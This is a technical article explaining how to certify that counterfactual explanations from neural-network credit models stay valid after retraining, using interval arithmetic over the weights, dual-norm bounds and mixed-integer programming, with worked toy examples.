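# Verified robustness certificates for counterfactual explanations of neural networks

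## Counterfactual explanations and what a certificate promises

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for an automated decision to go the other way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the idea and illustrated it with a loan. A lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the lender's model works. It gives them a reason for the refusal, grounds for complaint if the lender has the wrong income on file, and a goal to work towards. Research on this last use is called algorithmic recourse.

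The idea has some basis in European law. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that it could be appropriate to tell such a customer how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result, but this wording stops short of imposing a duty.

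Suppose the applicant spends a year getting to £45,000 and applies again, but the lender has since retrained its model on newer data and the new model has a slightly higher threshold. The lender refuses the loan again, although the applicant did exactly what the explanation recommended. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem and said that a counterfactual can guide future behaviour if the model and its environment change little, if the lender freezes the model for that applicant, or if the lender agrees by contract to honour the counterfactual for a set period. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020), the first study of how model updates affect recourse, points out that many lenders do none of this and retrain periodically. A contract would solve the applicant's problem, but *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*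 (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) warns that it may have unfavourable consequences for the bank, presumably because the bank would have to make loans that its current model would reject.

The remaining option is to choose a counterfactual at the outset that will still work after the model changes, and to have good grounds for thinking it will. A certificate provides such grounds through a proof, or a statistical statement with a stated confidence, that the counterfactual stays valid over a defined set or distribution of models. The base model is the one for which the lender computed the counterfactual, and the changed model is the one that later replaces it.

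### Why the nearest counterfactual is fragile

Take a model $f$ that turns an input $x$ (income, debts, length of the loan and so on) into a score between 0 and 1, and let the lender approve when the score is at least 0.5. For an applicant $x$ with a score below 0.5, a counterfactual is an altered input $x'$ with $f(x') \ge 0.5$. There are usually infinitely many, and the standard definition picks the nearest:

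$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 0.5,$$

where $d$ measures how much the applicant has to change. The search is a mirror image of training. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights; the search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, often with the same optimiser.

The trouble comes from minimising the distance to $x$. When the score is continuous and the features can vary continuously, any $x'$ with a score above 0.5 could move slightly closer to $x$ and still be approved. The nearest solution therefore sits on the decision boundary, where the score is exactly 0.5. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The model is $f(x) = \sigma(-x_1 + x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from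 0 to 1 and maps 0 to 0.5. We can read $x_1$ as debt and $x_2$ as income, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant at $(0.7, 0.5)$ has a score below 0.5, and raising income to 0.7 brings the score to exactly 0.5. If retraining then changes the weight on debt from $-1$ to $-1.05$, the sum inside the sigmoid becomes $-0.035$, the score drops to about 0.49, and the lender refuses.

Rawal and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They assume that retraining shifts the boundary by a random amount that averages zero, and that the changed model is more likely to approve a counterfactual the further it lies past the old boundary. Of two counterfactuals for the same applicant, the one that requires the smaller change then has at least as high an expected chance of failing. For a linear model, if the search stops with a constant probability $\rho$ at each step, the distances past the boundary follow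 an exponential distribution, and a parallel shift of the boundary by $s$ invalidates a share $1 - e^{-\rho s}$ of the counterfactuals. These assumptions are strong, since real retraining also tilts and bends the boundary, but measurements are consistent with the results. Jiang and colleagues computed exact nearest counterfactuals for small neural networks and tested them on 15 retrained networks per dataset. The share still valid was 63.3% on a consumer credit dataset, 48.5% on census income data, 25.6% on criminal recidivism data and 22% on home equity loans.

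Moving a counterfactual further past the decision boundary helps keep it valid, but not reliably. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) cites work on deep networks in which a high score from the base model was not enough to keep a counterfactual valid. In a strongly curved model, the score can be high at one point and low at another nearby.

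Three measures recur in nearly all the experiments. The basic one is validity. A counterfactual is valid for a model if that model gives it the desired decision. Another is the survival rate, the share of counterfactuals that remain valid on models that have actually been retrained or altered. Many papers call this validity after retraining.

Distance represents the effort a counterfactual demands, and it is usually measured with the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes over all features. Minimizing this norm tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to explain and act on. Features come in different units, so some scaling is necessary. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect, while Jiang and colleagues first rescale every continuous feature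 to run from 0 to 1. Distances from papers that use different scaling are therefore not comparable.

A counterfactual is plausible if the altered input looks like a real person's data. Without this requirement, a search may recommend a combination of age, income and debt that nobody has. The common measure of plausibility is the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 means the point sits among the data, and a larger value means it is an outlier.

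### The distance between two models

Most of the certificates concern feed-forward neural networks with ReLU activations. Such a network passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of biases $B$, and replaces every negative result with zero, which is all that the ReLU function $\max(0, \cdot)$ does:

$$V^{(0)} = x, \qquad V^{(i)} = \max\left(0,\; W^{(i)} V^{(i-1)} + B^{(i)}\right), \qquad f(x) = \sigma\left(W^{(k+1)} V^{(k)} + B^{(k+1)}\right).$$

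The last layer has no ReLU and passes a single number to the sigmoid. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, approval depends only on whether this number is at least zero. One toy network from Jiang and colleagues has two inputs, two hidden nodes and the output $\sigma(\max(0,x_1) - \max(0,x_2))$. The input $(1, 2)$ gives $-1$ before the sigmoid and is refused, while the counterfactual $(2.1, 2)$ gives $0.1$ and is approved.

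Write all the weights and biases of a network as one long vector $\theta$. The distance between two networks is then the $p$-norm of the difference of their vectors,

$$d_p(f_\theta, f_{\theta'}) = \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert_p .$$

With $p = \infty$, the usual choice in the experiments, this is the largest change in any single weight or bias. The radius $\delta$ is the largest distance that a certificate allows for, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes within that distance. A counterfactual is $\Delta$-robust if it is valid for every model that a change in $\Delta$ can produce. For $p = \infty$ these models fill a box, in which every weight and bias may independently take any value within $\delta$ of its value in the base model. For smaller $p$ the allowed models form a subset of the same box, because no single weight or bias can change by more than the $p$-norm of the whole change. A proof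 for the box therefore covers them too.

Subtracting one vector from the other makes sense only if their entries correspond, so both networks must have the same architecture, with the same number of layers and the same number of nodes in each. If the lender adds a layer or switches to decision trees, the distance is undefined. Kostrzewa et al. (2026) criticize methods with formal guarantees for this limitation in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*. They argue that these methods apply to few model families and treat every model change as a perturbation of the weights.

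Distance between weights is also only a loose guide to whether two models agree, though it is convenient to reason about. Swapping the two hidden nodes of the toy network, together with their connections, leaves its function exactly the same, but changes the output weights from $1$ and $-1$ to $-1$ and $1$. This puts the new network at a distance of 2 from the original. Lowering the first output weight from 1 to 0.95 moves the network by only 0.05, but that is enough to turn the approval at $(2.1, 2)$ into a refusal. How far real retraining moves the weights has to be measured.

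Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, brought bounded parameter change into recourse. Their method, ROAR, looks for the input that does best under the most damaging change in $\Delta$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \max_{\theta' \in \Delta} \; \ell\left(f_{\theta'}(x'), 1\right) + \lambda\, d(x, x'),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is small when the model gives the desired decision and $\lambda$ sets the price of distance. The algorithm alternates between finding a harmful change of weights and moving $x'$ a step to repair the damage. It gives no proof. For a neural network it works on a linear approximation around the input, and the search for the worst change may stop at a local maximum, as the account of ROAR in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) makes clear, so a worse change can go unnoticed. The results are still fairly good on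 robustness. When Jiang and colleagues checked ROAR's counterfactuals exactly, between 94.7% and 100% were $\Delta$-robust at the larger of two radii, depending on the dataset. The price was high: on the census income data the average distance was 0.877, against 0.009 for the nearest counterfactuals, and the local outlier factor was 12.5 against 1.41.

### Proof, probability and measured survival

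Papers use "robust" for claims of quite different strength. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, insist that robustness is always relative to some set or distribution of possible future models, and that a guarantee holds only within the scope its authors stated.

The strongest claim is that the counterfactual is valid for every model in $\Delta$. Because the set is infinite, testing models one at a time cannot prove this. Jiang and colleagues prove it with an interval abstraction, which replaces each weight in the network with the range of values it may take. The proof has no sampling error and requires no assumption about which changes are likely. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count such global guarantees among the main things that exact optimisation adds to gradient-based heuristics, but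 identify scalability as the persistent difficulty.

A proof doesn't establish that the changed model will be in $\Delta$, but the lender can check this after retraining by subtracting the old weights from the new. If no weight has changed by more than $\delta$, every certified counterfactual still holds. If one has, the lender knows it needs to recheck its earlier promises. A counterfactual may still be valid outside $\Delta$, but the certificate doesn't cover that case. A more serious cost, and I think the central one, is severity.

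 A single combination of weights that no training run would ever produce is enough to deny a counterfactual its certificate.

A weaker claim puts a distribution $Q$ over the changed models and bounds the probability of success:

$$\Pr_{f \sim Q}\left[f(x') \ge 0.5\right] \ge r .$$

If the evidence is a random sample of models, the guarantee also has a confidence level, which accounts for the chance that the sample is misleading. A probabilistic guarantee tolerates rare failures, so it can hold where a proof for every model is impossible. It applies only to the chosen distribution $Q$, so a bound for random noise on the weights need not hold for retraining on resampled data. With $r = 0.995$, a given applicant's counterfactual has at most a one in 200 chance of failing, but because a lender deploys one model at a time, many applicants' counterfactuals could fail together.

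In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, Duell and Fan (2026) treat the weights as uncertain from the start and bound how far a counterfactual's average score can fall when new data shift the distribution over weights. The bound depends on the size of that shift, which is unknown until the update has happened.

The third sort of evidence is the survival rate on models that researchers retrained. Because it comes from retraining itself, it requires no assumption about how weights move. But it covers only the models tried and, by extrapolation, others produced in the same way. The samples are also often small. Kostrzewa and Zięba found that many evaluations used a single changed model per dataset. Even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 18%, and this calculation optimistically assumes that the 15 models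 are independent draws from the models the lender might deploy next.

Counterfactuals can survive every retraining run in a test and still fail certification. In tests by Jiang and colleagues on the consumer credit dataset, all the counterfactuals from Robust Bayesian Recourse, a method that guards against shifts in the data, survived retraining. Only 62% of them were $\Delta$-robust at a radius of 0.02, and none were at 0.091. These results are compatible because the box contains combinations of weights that the 15 retraining runs never reached. A lender who retrains differently might reach some of them or leave the box altogether.

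Proofs were rare when the survey by Jiang and colleagues appeared in 2024. Of the 18 methods it lists for robustness to model change, ten had no guarantee, four had a probabilistic one and four had a deterministic one. Two of the deterministic guarantees held only for linear models, and the other two, both by Jiang and colleagues, covered neural networks.

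## Proof by interval arithmetic over the weights

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers, so one calculation can cover every network in the box. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and multiplies an input of 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Working through the network layer by layer gives a range for the final score. If the whole range is on the approving side of the threshold, every network in the box approves.

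*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) introduced "interval neural networks", whose weights are ranges, to shrink large networks before verifying them. They were only later used for counterfactuals. The method merges neurons within a layer and gives each merged connection a range that covers the original weights. Suppose weights of 7, 8, 10 and 11 connect two neurons to two others, and the method merges each pair. The new connection gets the range from 7 to 11, multiplied by two because the merged neuron replaces two neurons whose contributions were added together. A commercial optimiser failed to finish on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It could solve the merged versions, but they gave a wider output range.

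Jiang and colleagues use the same object for a different purpose, without merging anything. Each range represents how retraining might change one weight, and the input is a single point, the counterfactual.

### What the abstraction proves

Write the weights and biases of the base model as $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_d$. The interval abstraction gives each of them the range $[\theta_i - \delta,\, \theta_i + \delta]$. For an input $x$ it produces a range of scores $[l, u]$, and there are three possible outcomes:

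$$\mathcal{I}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{approve}) & \text{if } l \ge 0.5, \\ 0 \ (\text{refuse}) & \text{if } u < 0.5, \\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Two lemmas connect the abstraction to the set $\Delta$ of allowed changes. The first states that an allowed change moves no single parameter by more than $\delta$, whichever $p$-norm measures it. The second follows from the first and states that the abstraction covers every model that a change in $\Delta$ can produce. For $p$ below $\infty$, the abstraction also covers models that no allowed change can produce, possibly a great many. A corner of the box, where all $d$ parameters have shifted by $\delta$, lies at an $\ell_2$ distance of $\delta\sqrt{d}$ from the base model. With 10,000 parameters, that is 100 times the distance an $\ell_2$ limit of $\delta$ would allow.

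Interval arithmetic may therefore fail to certify a counterfactual that is robust, but it never certifies one that is not. By the usual definitions, given in *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), a method is sound if it declares a property true only when it is true, and complete if it confirms the property whenever it is true. Interval arithmetic is always sound, but complete only in some cases.

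Jiang and colleagues also use the word "sound" for something else, a property of $\Delta$ itself. Their three definitions, for an applicant $x$ whom the base model refuses and a counterfactual $x'$, are:

- $x'$ is $\Delta$-robust if $\mathcal{I}(x') = 1$.
- $\Delta$ is sound for $x$ if $\mathcal{I}(x) = 0$, so that every allowed model still refuses the original application.
- $x'$ is strictly $\Delta$-robust if both hold.

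The first definition is slightly stricter than validity for every model in $\Delta$, because the abstraction can include outputs that no model in $\Delta$ produces. The two are equivalent when $p = \infty$ and the output range is exact.

The 2022 paper made soundness a condition of $\Delta$-robustness. The reason given was that robustness becomes vacuous if an allowed model change already reverses the original refusal, because $x'$ explains nothing for that changed model. The 2024 version moves the condition into the strict variant, on the grounds that many applications can do without it. This seems right for applicants, since a model that approves them both before and after they act on $x'$ does them no harm.

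The condition also limits how large a radius one can study. In their 2022 experiments, Jiang and colleagues retrained on growing shares of new data and stopped at the largest radius for which $\Delta$ was sound for at least 50 test inputs. That radius was 0.11 on a diabetes dataset and on small-business loans, 0.05 on consumer credit and 0.02 on air-pollution data. They add that an unsound $\Delta$ may contain just a few changes that reverse the refusal, so larger sets can still be worth testing.

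The lemmas take $\delta$ as given. A lender might estimate it from past retraining, but some recent work derives provable ranges for the weights. Sosnin and colleagues bound the set of parameters that a training run could reach if someone altered, removed or added some of the training data. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from such a set, covering all training datasets that differ from the original in at most $k$ places. It then passes one fixed input through a network whose weights are intervals, as the certificates for counterfactuals do. A box obtained this way provably contains the weights that training could produce, but only under the data changes that the analysis allowed for. Kostrzewa and Zięba also found that one can infer little about other kinds of model change from guarantees for bounded weight changes.

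### Linear models and the dual norm

The linear model $f(x) = \sigma(-x_1 + x_2)$, with debt $x_1$ and income $x_2$, illustrates the method. The margin is the input to the sigmoid, and approval requires a margin of at least zero. With $\delta = 0.1$ and no bias, the weight on debt ranges over $[-1.1, -0.9]$ and the weight on income over $[0.9, 1.1]$. Because both features are positive, the margin is lowest when both weights are at the lower ends of their ranges and highest when both are at the upper ends.

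| Debt and income | Margin | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (the applicant) | −0.32 to −0.08 | 0.42 to 0.48 | every model refuses |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 0.465 to 0.535 | undefined |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.488 to 0.562 | undefined |
| 0.7 and 0.86 | 0.004 to 0.316 | 0.501 to 0.578 | every model approves |

So $\Delta$ is sound for this applicant, the nearest counterfactual gets no certificate, and the point $(0.7, 0.86)$ is strictly $\Delta$-robust. Jiang and colleagues reach the same conclusions about robustness. But for $(0.7, 0.7)$ they report a range of 0.45 to 0.53 and assign the point to class 0, although the outcome is undefined by their definition.

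The share of models in the box that approve can vary widely when the outcome is undefined. At $(0.7, 0.7)$ exactly half of them approve. At $(0.7, 0.8)$ less than 6% refuse, but there is still no certificate. Jiang and colleagues leave the undefined case to future work because they want a worst-case guarantee.

A general rule sits behind the table. Let the margin be $w \cdot x + b$. If the weights change by $u$ and the bias by $v$, the margin changes by $u \cdot x + v$, which is the inner product of the change $(u, v)$ with the extended input $(x, 1)$. By Hölder's inequality, a change with $p$-norm at most $\delta$ can lower this by at most $\delta$ times the dual norm of the extended input, and some allowed change achieves exactly that. The counterfactual $x'$ is therefore valid for every model in $\Delta$ precisely when

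$$w \cdot x' + b \;\ge\; \delta\, \lVert (x', 1) \rVert_q , \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1 .$$

For $p = \infty$ the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values. If the bias is fixed, as in the example, the extra 1 drops out. At $(0.7, 0.86)$ the margin is 0.16 and the rule requires $0.1 \times 1.56 = 0.156$, so the point just passes. For $p = 2$ the dual norm is again the $\ell_2$ norm. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) uses this case to bound the change in a linear layer's output by the length of its input times the size of the weight change.

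Under this rule, the margin a counterfactual needs grows with the size of its feature values, so a fixed safety margin is unsuitable. This can change which recommendation requires the smallest change. In the base model, the applicant can either raise income by 0.2 or cut debt by 0.2. With a certificate at $\delta = 0.1$, income must rise by about 0.36 but debt must fall by only 0.29, because cutting debt reduces the number that the uncertain weight multiplies.

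That preference comes partly from how the lender records the data. Suppose one lender records debt and another records the share of debt repaid, and their models make identical decisions. If the bias may vary too, the same applicant can get a certificate from one lender but not the other, because the norm depends on each scale's zero point.

No counterfactual can have a certificate if the radius $\delta$ is too large. If $\delta$ is larger than every weight and the bias in absolute value, the box contains a model with zero weights and a slightly negative bias, which refuses everyone. In a neural network, this condition only needs to hold for the weights and bias of the last layer. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (Meyer, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three linear models that differ only in their bias. Their margins are $x_1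 - x_2$ minus 1.5, 2 or 2.5, the desired decision is here a negative margin, and $\delta = 2$. The model with a bias of $-1.5$ has no robust counterfactual. The best one is the origin for the model with $-2$, and $(0, 0.5)$ for the model with $-2.5$. Whether a certificate is possible therefore depends on which model the lender trains.

The dual norm also shows how much replacing an $\ell_2$ ball with a box increases the required margin. The margin is $\delta$ times the $\ell_1$ norm for the box and $\delta$ times the $\ell_2$ norm for the ball. With debt held at 0.7, the box requires an income of 0.856 and the ball only 0.807. For $n$ features, the $\ell_1$ norm can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times the $\ell_2$ norm, with equality when all the entries have the same magnitude, so with 100 features the box can require ten times the margin. The difference is smaller for inputs that are mostly zeros,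 such as those with categories coded as yes-or-no columns, because only the nonzero entries count. A lender with a linear model who limits change in the $\ell_2$ norm should use the dual-norm rule directly instead of the box.

Meyer and colleagues handle the original refusal differently. They remove from the box the models that change the decision on $x$ and ask for validity only on the rest, rather than requiring every model in the box to leave that decision unchanged. In their example, the base margin is $x_1 - x_2 - 2$, the original input is $(4, 1)$, and the counterfactual is $(-4, -1)$, with a base margin of $-5$. At $\delta = 2$, the extended input has an $\ell_1$ norm of 6, so the margin ranges over $-5 \pm 12$, or $[-17, 7]$, and plain interval arithmetic gives no certificate.

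The model that produces the 7 also reverses the decision on the original input. If we exclude models that do this, the rest satisfy $4w_1 + w_2 + b \ge 0$. The margin at the counterfactual, $-(4w_1 + w_2) + b$, is then at most $2b$. Since $b$ lies between $-4$ and 0, the worst case is a margin of 0, which Meyer and colleagues count as robust.

They argue that nobody needs a counterfactual once the model has changed its decision on the original input. That is true for someone who hasn't acted yet. But someone who has already moved from $x$ to $x'$ could face one of the removed models, which would have given them the desired decision at $x$ but denies it at $x'$. Such a certificate doesn't protect them, whereas a $\Delta$-robust counterfactual in the sense of Jiang and colleagues does.

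### A network with one hidden layer

The toy network $\sigma(\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2))$ adds a hidden layer. It refuses the input $(1, 2)$, and with $x_2$ held at 2 its decision boundary is at $x_1 = 2$. Let $\delta = 0.05$ and keep the biases at zero, as Jiang and colleagues do in their example. The hidden neurons had weights of 1 and 0, and these become $[0.95, 1.05]$ and $[-0.05, 0.05]$. A connection that was absent in effect can now carry a small signal of either sign. For positive inputs, as long as the results stay positive, the two hidden values lie in

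$$h_1 \in [\,0.95x_1 - 0.05x_2,\; 1.05x_1 + 0.05x_2\,], \qquad h_2 \in [\,0.95x_2 - 0.05x_1,\; 1.05x_2 + 0.05x_1\,].$$

The output weights are $[0.95, 1.05]$ for $h_1$ and $[-1.05, -0.95]$ for $h_2$. The lowest margin combines the smallest $h_1$ with the weight 0.95 and the largest $h_2$ with the weight $-1.05$:

$$0.95\,(0.95x_1 - 0.05x_2) - 1.05\,(1.05x_2 + 0.05x_1) \;=\; 0.85x_1 - 1.15x_2 .$$

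At the original input $(1, 2)$ the margin runs from $-1.45$ to $-0.55$, so $\Delta$ is sound. At the earlier counterfactual $(2.1, 2)$ it runs from $-0.515$ to $0.715$, so the outcome is undefined. That counterfactual can be certified only up to a radius of about 0.008. With $x_2 = 2$, the lowest margin reaches zero at $x_1 = 2.3/0.85 \approx 2.71$. The applicant therefore has to raise $x_1$ by 1.71 for a certificate, about 70% more than the increase of 1 needed under the base model, even though no weight has moved by more than 0.05.

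Variation in each layer's weights shifts the certified point further. If only the two output weights could vary, the point would be at $x_1 \approx 2.21$. If only the hidden weights could vary, it would be at 2.44. When both can vary, it is at 2.71. The combined shift is slightly more than the sum of the separate shifts because the errors of the first layer pass through the altered weights of the second. If the three biases may also vary by 0.05, the certified point moves to about 2.88.

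One network in the box has weights of 0.95 and $-0.05$ into the first hidden neuron, 0.05 and 1.05 into the second, and output weights of 0.95 and $-1.05$. Its margin at $(2.7, 2)$ is $-0.005$, so its output is a refusal. The result is therefore not an artefact of the calculation.

Interval arithmetic is exact for any ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output. The input is fixed and each hidden neuron has its own weights, so one neuron can take its lowest value while another takes its highest. The ReLU function never decreases, so it maps the ends of each neuron's range to the ends of the range of hidden values. Hidden values are never negative, so the margin is lowest when each output weight is at its lower end. If that lower end is positive, the lowest margin uses the smallest hidden value, and if it is negative, the largest. Each hidden value feeds only one output, so it never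 has to be at both ends at once. A single network in the box can therefore have all of these values together, and its margin is the lower end of the computed range.

For such networks, the method is complete as well as sound when $p = \infty$. It also takes little computation, since it tracks two numbers per neuron instead of one. In their 2022 experiments, Jiang and colleagues used $p = \infty$ and trained networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They computed the ranges by MILP, but one pass of interval arithmetic would have given the same answers.

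### Where the ranges become loose

The argument fails as soon as one uncertain value feeds two places. Consider a network in which a first neuron $h$ feeds two neurons in a second hidden layer, and the output subtracts one from the other and adds 0.5. All its weights are 1, apart from the $-1$ for the subtraction, the input is 1, and the biases are fixed. With $\delta = 0.1$, $h$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval arithmetic takes $h = 0.9$ for the branch that the output adds and $h = 1.1$ for the branch that it subtracts, and arrives at a lowest margin of

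$$0.9^3 - 1.1^3 + 0.5 = -0.102 .$$

No network can do this, because $h$ must have the same value in both branches. The true worst case is $h = 1.1$, which gives $1.1 \times (0.81 - 1.21) + 0.5 = 0.06$. This is positive, so every model in the box approves, but the outcome of the interval proof is undefined.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this loss by tightness, the width of the exact range divided by the width of the computed one. Tightness is 1 when the intervals are exact and near 0 when they are almost useless. In the example it is 0.73. With five single neurons in a row before the fork instead of one, it drops to 0.44, because the range of the shared value widens with each layer and the calculation uses both ends of that range.

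Comparing two outputs causes the same problem with only one hidden layer. The 2022 paper by Jiang and colleagues describes a method for networks with one output per class, which requires the lowest value of the desired output to exceed the highest value of the other. In the paper's example, the approving output is $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, the refusing output is $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, $\delta = 0.1$, and the biases are zero. At the point $(2.5, 2)$, the first hidden neuron lies between 0.05 and 0.95, while the second is zero in every model. The approving output then ranges from 0.045 to 1.045 and the refusing output from $-0.095$ to $0.095$. These ranges overlap, so the method cannot certify the point.

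But the approving output is 0.045 only when the hidden neuron is at 0.05, and the refusing output is 0.095 only when the neuron is at 0.95, so no single model can produce both values for the same input. The approving output has a weight of at least 0.9 on this neuron and the refusing output a weight of at most 0.1. The approving output therefore exceeds the refusing one by at least $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$, and every model approves. With $x_2 = 2$, all models approve from $x_1 \approx 2.44$ onwards, but comparing the two ranges gives a certificate only beyond 2.57. A simple remedy is to subtract one output from the other first and compute a single range for the difference, which makes the result exact again for networks with one hidden layer.

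The multi-class version compares ranges in the same way. The abstraction assigns class $c$ to an input if the lower end of the range for $c$ is at least as high as the upper end for every other class. Otherwise the outcome is undefined. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three outputs, $h_1 - h_2$, $0.5h_2$ and $h_2 - h_1$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the hidden values of the toy network and $\delta$ is again 0.05. The original input $(2, 2)$ belongs to the second class. For this input, the second output ranges from 0.70 to 1.32 and the other two range from $-0.6$ to $0.6$, so $\Delta$ is sound. The point $(3, 1)$ is a counterfactual for the first class. Its first output is at least 1.40, its second at most 0.82 and its third at most $-1.40$, so it is strictly $\Delta$-robust for that class.

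These numbers are the outputs before the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Comparing them before softmax is safer because softmax makes each probability depend on all the outputs. The paper reports a probability of at most 0.51 for the second class at $(2, 2)$, but the base model itself gives 0.576.

Research on a different problem, in which the network is fixed and the input varies within a small range, as when an attacker slightly alters an image, has long shown that interval bounds can be loose. *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019) notes that the bounds are simple and take little computation but can be extremely loose for deep networks. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes the looseness to the dependencies between nodes that interval arithmetic ignores. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval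 Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is some true statement about its behaviour around those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They proved a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer.

These results don't carry over directly to counterfactuals, where the weights vary and the input is fixed. When the input varies, all the neurons in the first hidden layer depend on the same uncertain values, so the bounds can start to loosen there. Varying weights don't cause this problem in the first hidden layer, because each neuron has its own weights. Interval arithmetic therefore gives exact bounds over the weights for networks with one hidden layer and one output, which are among the hard cases for varying inputs. From the second hidden layer on, neurons share uncertain inputs in both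 problems, so the bounds can be loose in both.

Meyer and colleagues adapt CROWN-IBP to uncertain weights, which can give tighter bounds than plain interval arithmetic without an exact calculation. The method finds two linear functions of the weights that bound the true margin from below and above throughout the box, then takes the range of those functions. If a weight affects the margin by more than one route, a linear function combines those effects, so some opposing effects can cancel before the method takes any range. Meyer and colleagues prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than those from plain interval arithmetic. For a single linear layer, both methods give the same bounds, which are $[-17, 7]$ in the example above.

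An exact answer for deeper networks requires optimisation. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal define an interval network's output by picking one value from each weight's range and passing the same hidden values to every neuron in the next layer. They show that a MILP can encode these choices exactly, which removes the looseness in the fork example but takes far more computing time.

This depends on every connection having its own weight. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, many connections share one stored weight, so their worst-case values can't be chosen separately. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that with such sharing, even for one fixed input and a very narrow box, checking all the models is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. No MILP of reasonable size can express that problem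 in general, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal. The proof requires at least one weight shared by two connections, so it doesn't apply to the fully connected networks that Jiang and colleagues certify.

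## Exact checking by mixed-integer programming and its cost

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds in deeper networks because it can take the same hidden value at its lowest for one neuron and at its highest for another. An exact check must use one number for that value throughout, as mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) does. A MILP minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Jiang and colleagues adapted an encoding that Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal devised for merged networks, and solve it with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

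### The encoding line by line

The features of the counterfactual enter as constants, $v^{(0)} = x'$. Each neuron $j$ in hidden layer $i$ gets a real variable $v_j^{(i)}$ for its value and a binary variable $\xi_j^{(i)}$, which is 1 if the ReLU switches the neuron off and 0 if the neuron is on. The lowest and highest sums that the neuron can receive are

$$L_j^{(i)} = \sum_l \left(W_{jl}^{(i)} - \delta\right) v_l^{(i-1)} + B_j^{(i)} - \delta, \qquad U_j^{(i)} = \sum_l \left(W_{jl}^{(i)} + \delta\right) v_l^{(i-1)} + B_j^{(i)} + \delta,$$

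and the neuron has four constraints, in which $M$ is a large constant:

$$v_j^{(i)} \ge 0, \qquad v_j^{(i)} \ge L_j^{(i)}, \qquad v_j^{(i)} \le U_j^{(i)} + M\xi_j^{(i)}, \qquad v_j^{(i)} \le M\left(1 - \xi_j^{(i)}\right).$$

If $\xi = 0$, the last constraint has no effect, and the value can lie anywhere between $L$ (or zero, if $L$ is negative) and $U$. If $\xi = 1$, the last constraint forces the value to zero, which $v \ge L$ allows only when $L \le 0$, that is, when some choice of weights switches the neuron off. The output node has no ReLU, so its variable only has to lie between its own $L$ and $U$, and the program minimises it. If the minimum is at least zero, every network in the box approves and the counterfactual is certified. If it is negative, the solution describes a network in the box that refuses.

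The encoding bounds each product of a weight and a hidden value instead of making the weight a variable, because a linear program cannot contain a product of two unknowns. If the hidden value $v$ is nonnegative and the weight ranges over $[W-\delta, W+\delta]$, the product takes exactly the values from $(W-\delta)v$ to $(W+\delta)v$, and both bounds are linear in $v$. Every solution corresponds to an actual network, because all the weights and the bias of a neuron can be shifted by the same fraction of $\delta$ to give its sum the required value, without affecting any other neuron. The encoding is therefore exact for the box defined by the $\infty$-norm. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the allowed change in each weight depends on the changes in the others, so the encoding is sound but not exact.

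The fork from the previous section shows the gain. A first neuron $h$ between 0.9 and 1.1 feeds two neurons $a$ and $b$, and the output subtracts $b$ from $a$ and adds 0.5. The program has a single variable for $h$. It contains $a \ge 0.9h$ and $b \le 1.1h$, so the output is at least

$$0.9 \times 0.9h - 1.1 \times 1.1h + 0.5 = 0.5 - 0.4h .$$

At $h = 1.1$ this is 0.06, the true worst case, where interval arithmetic arrived at $-0.102$.

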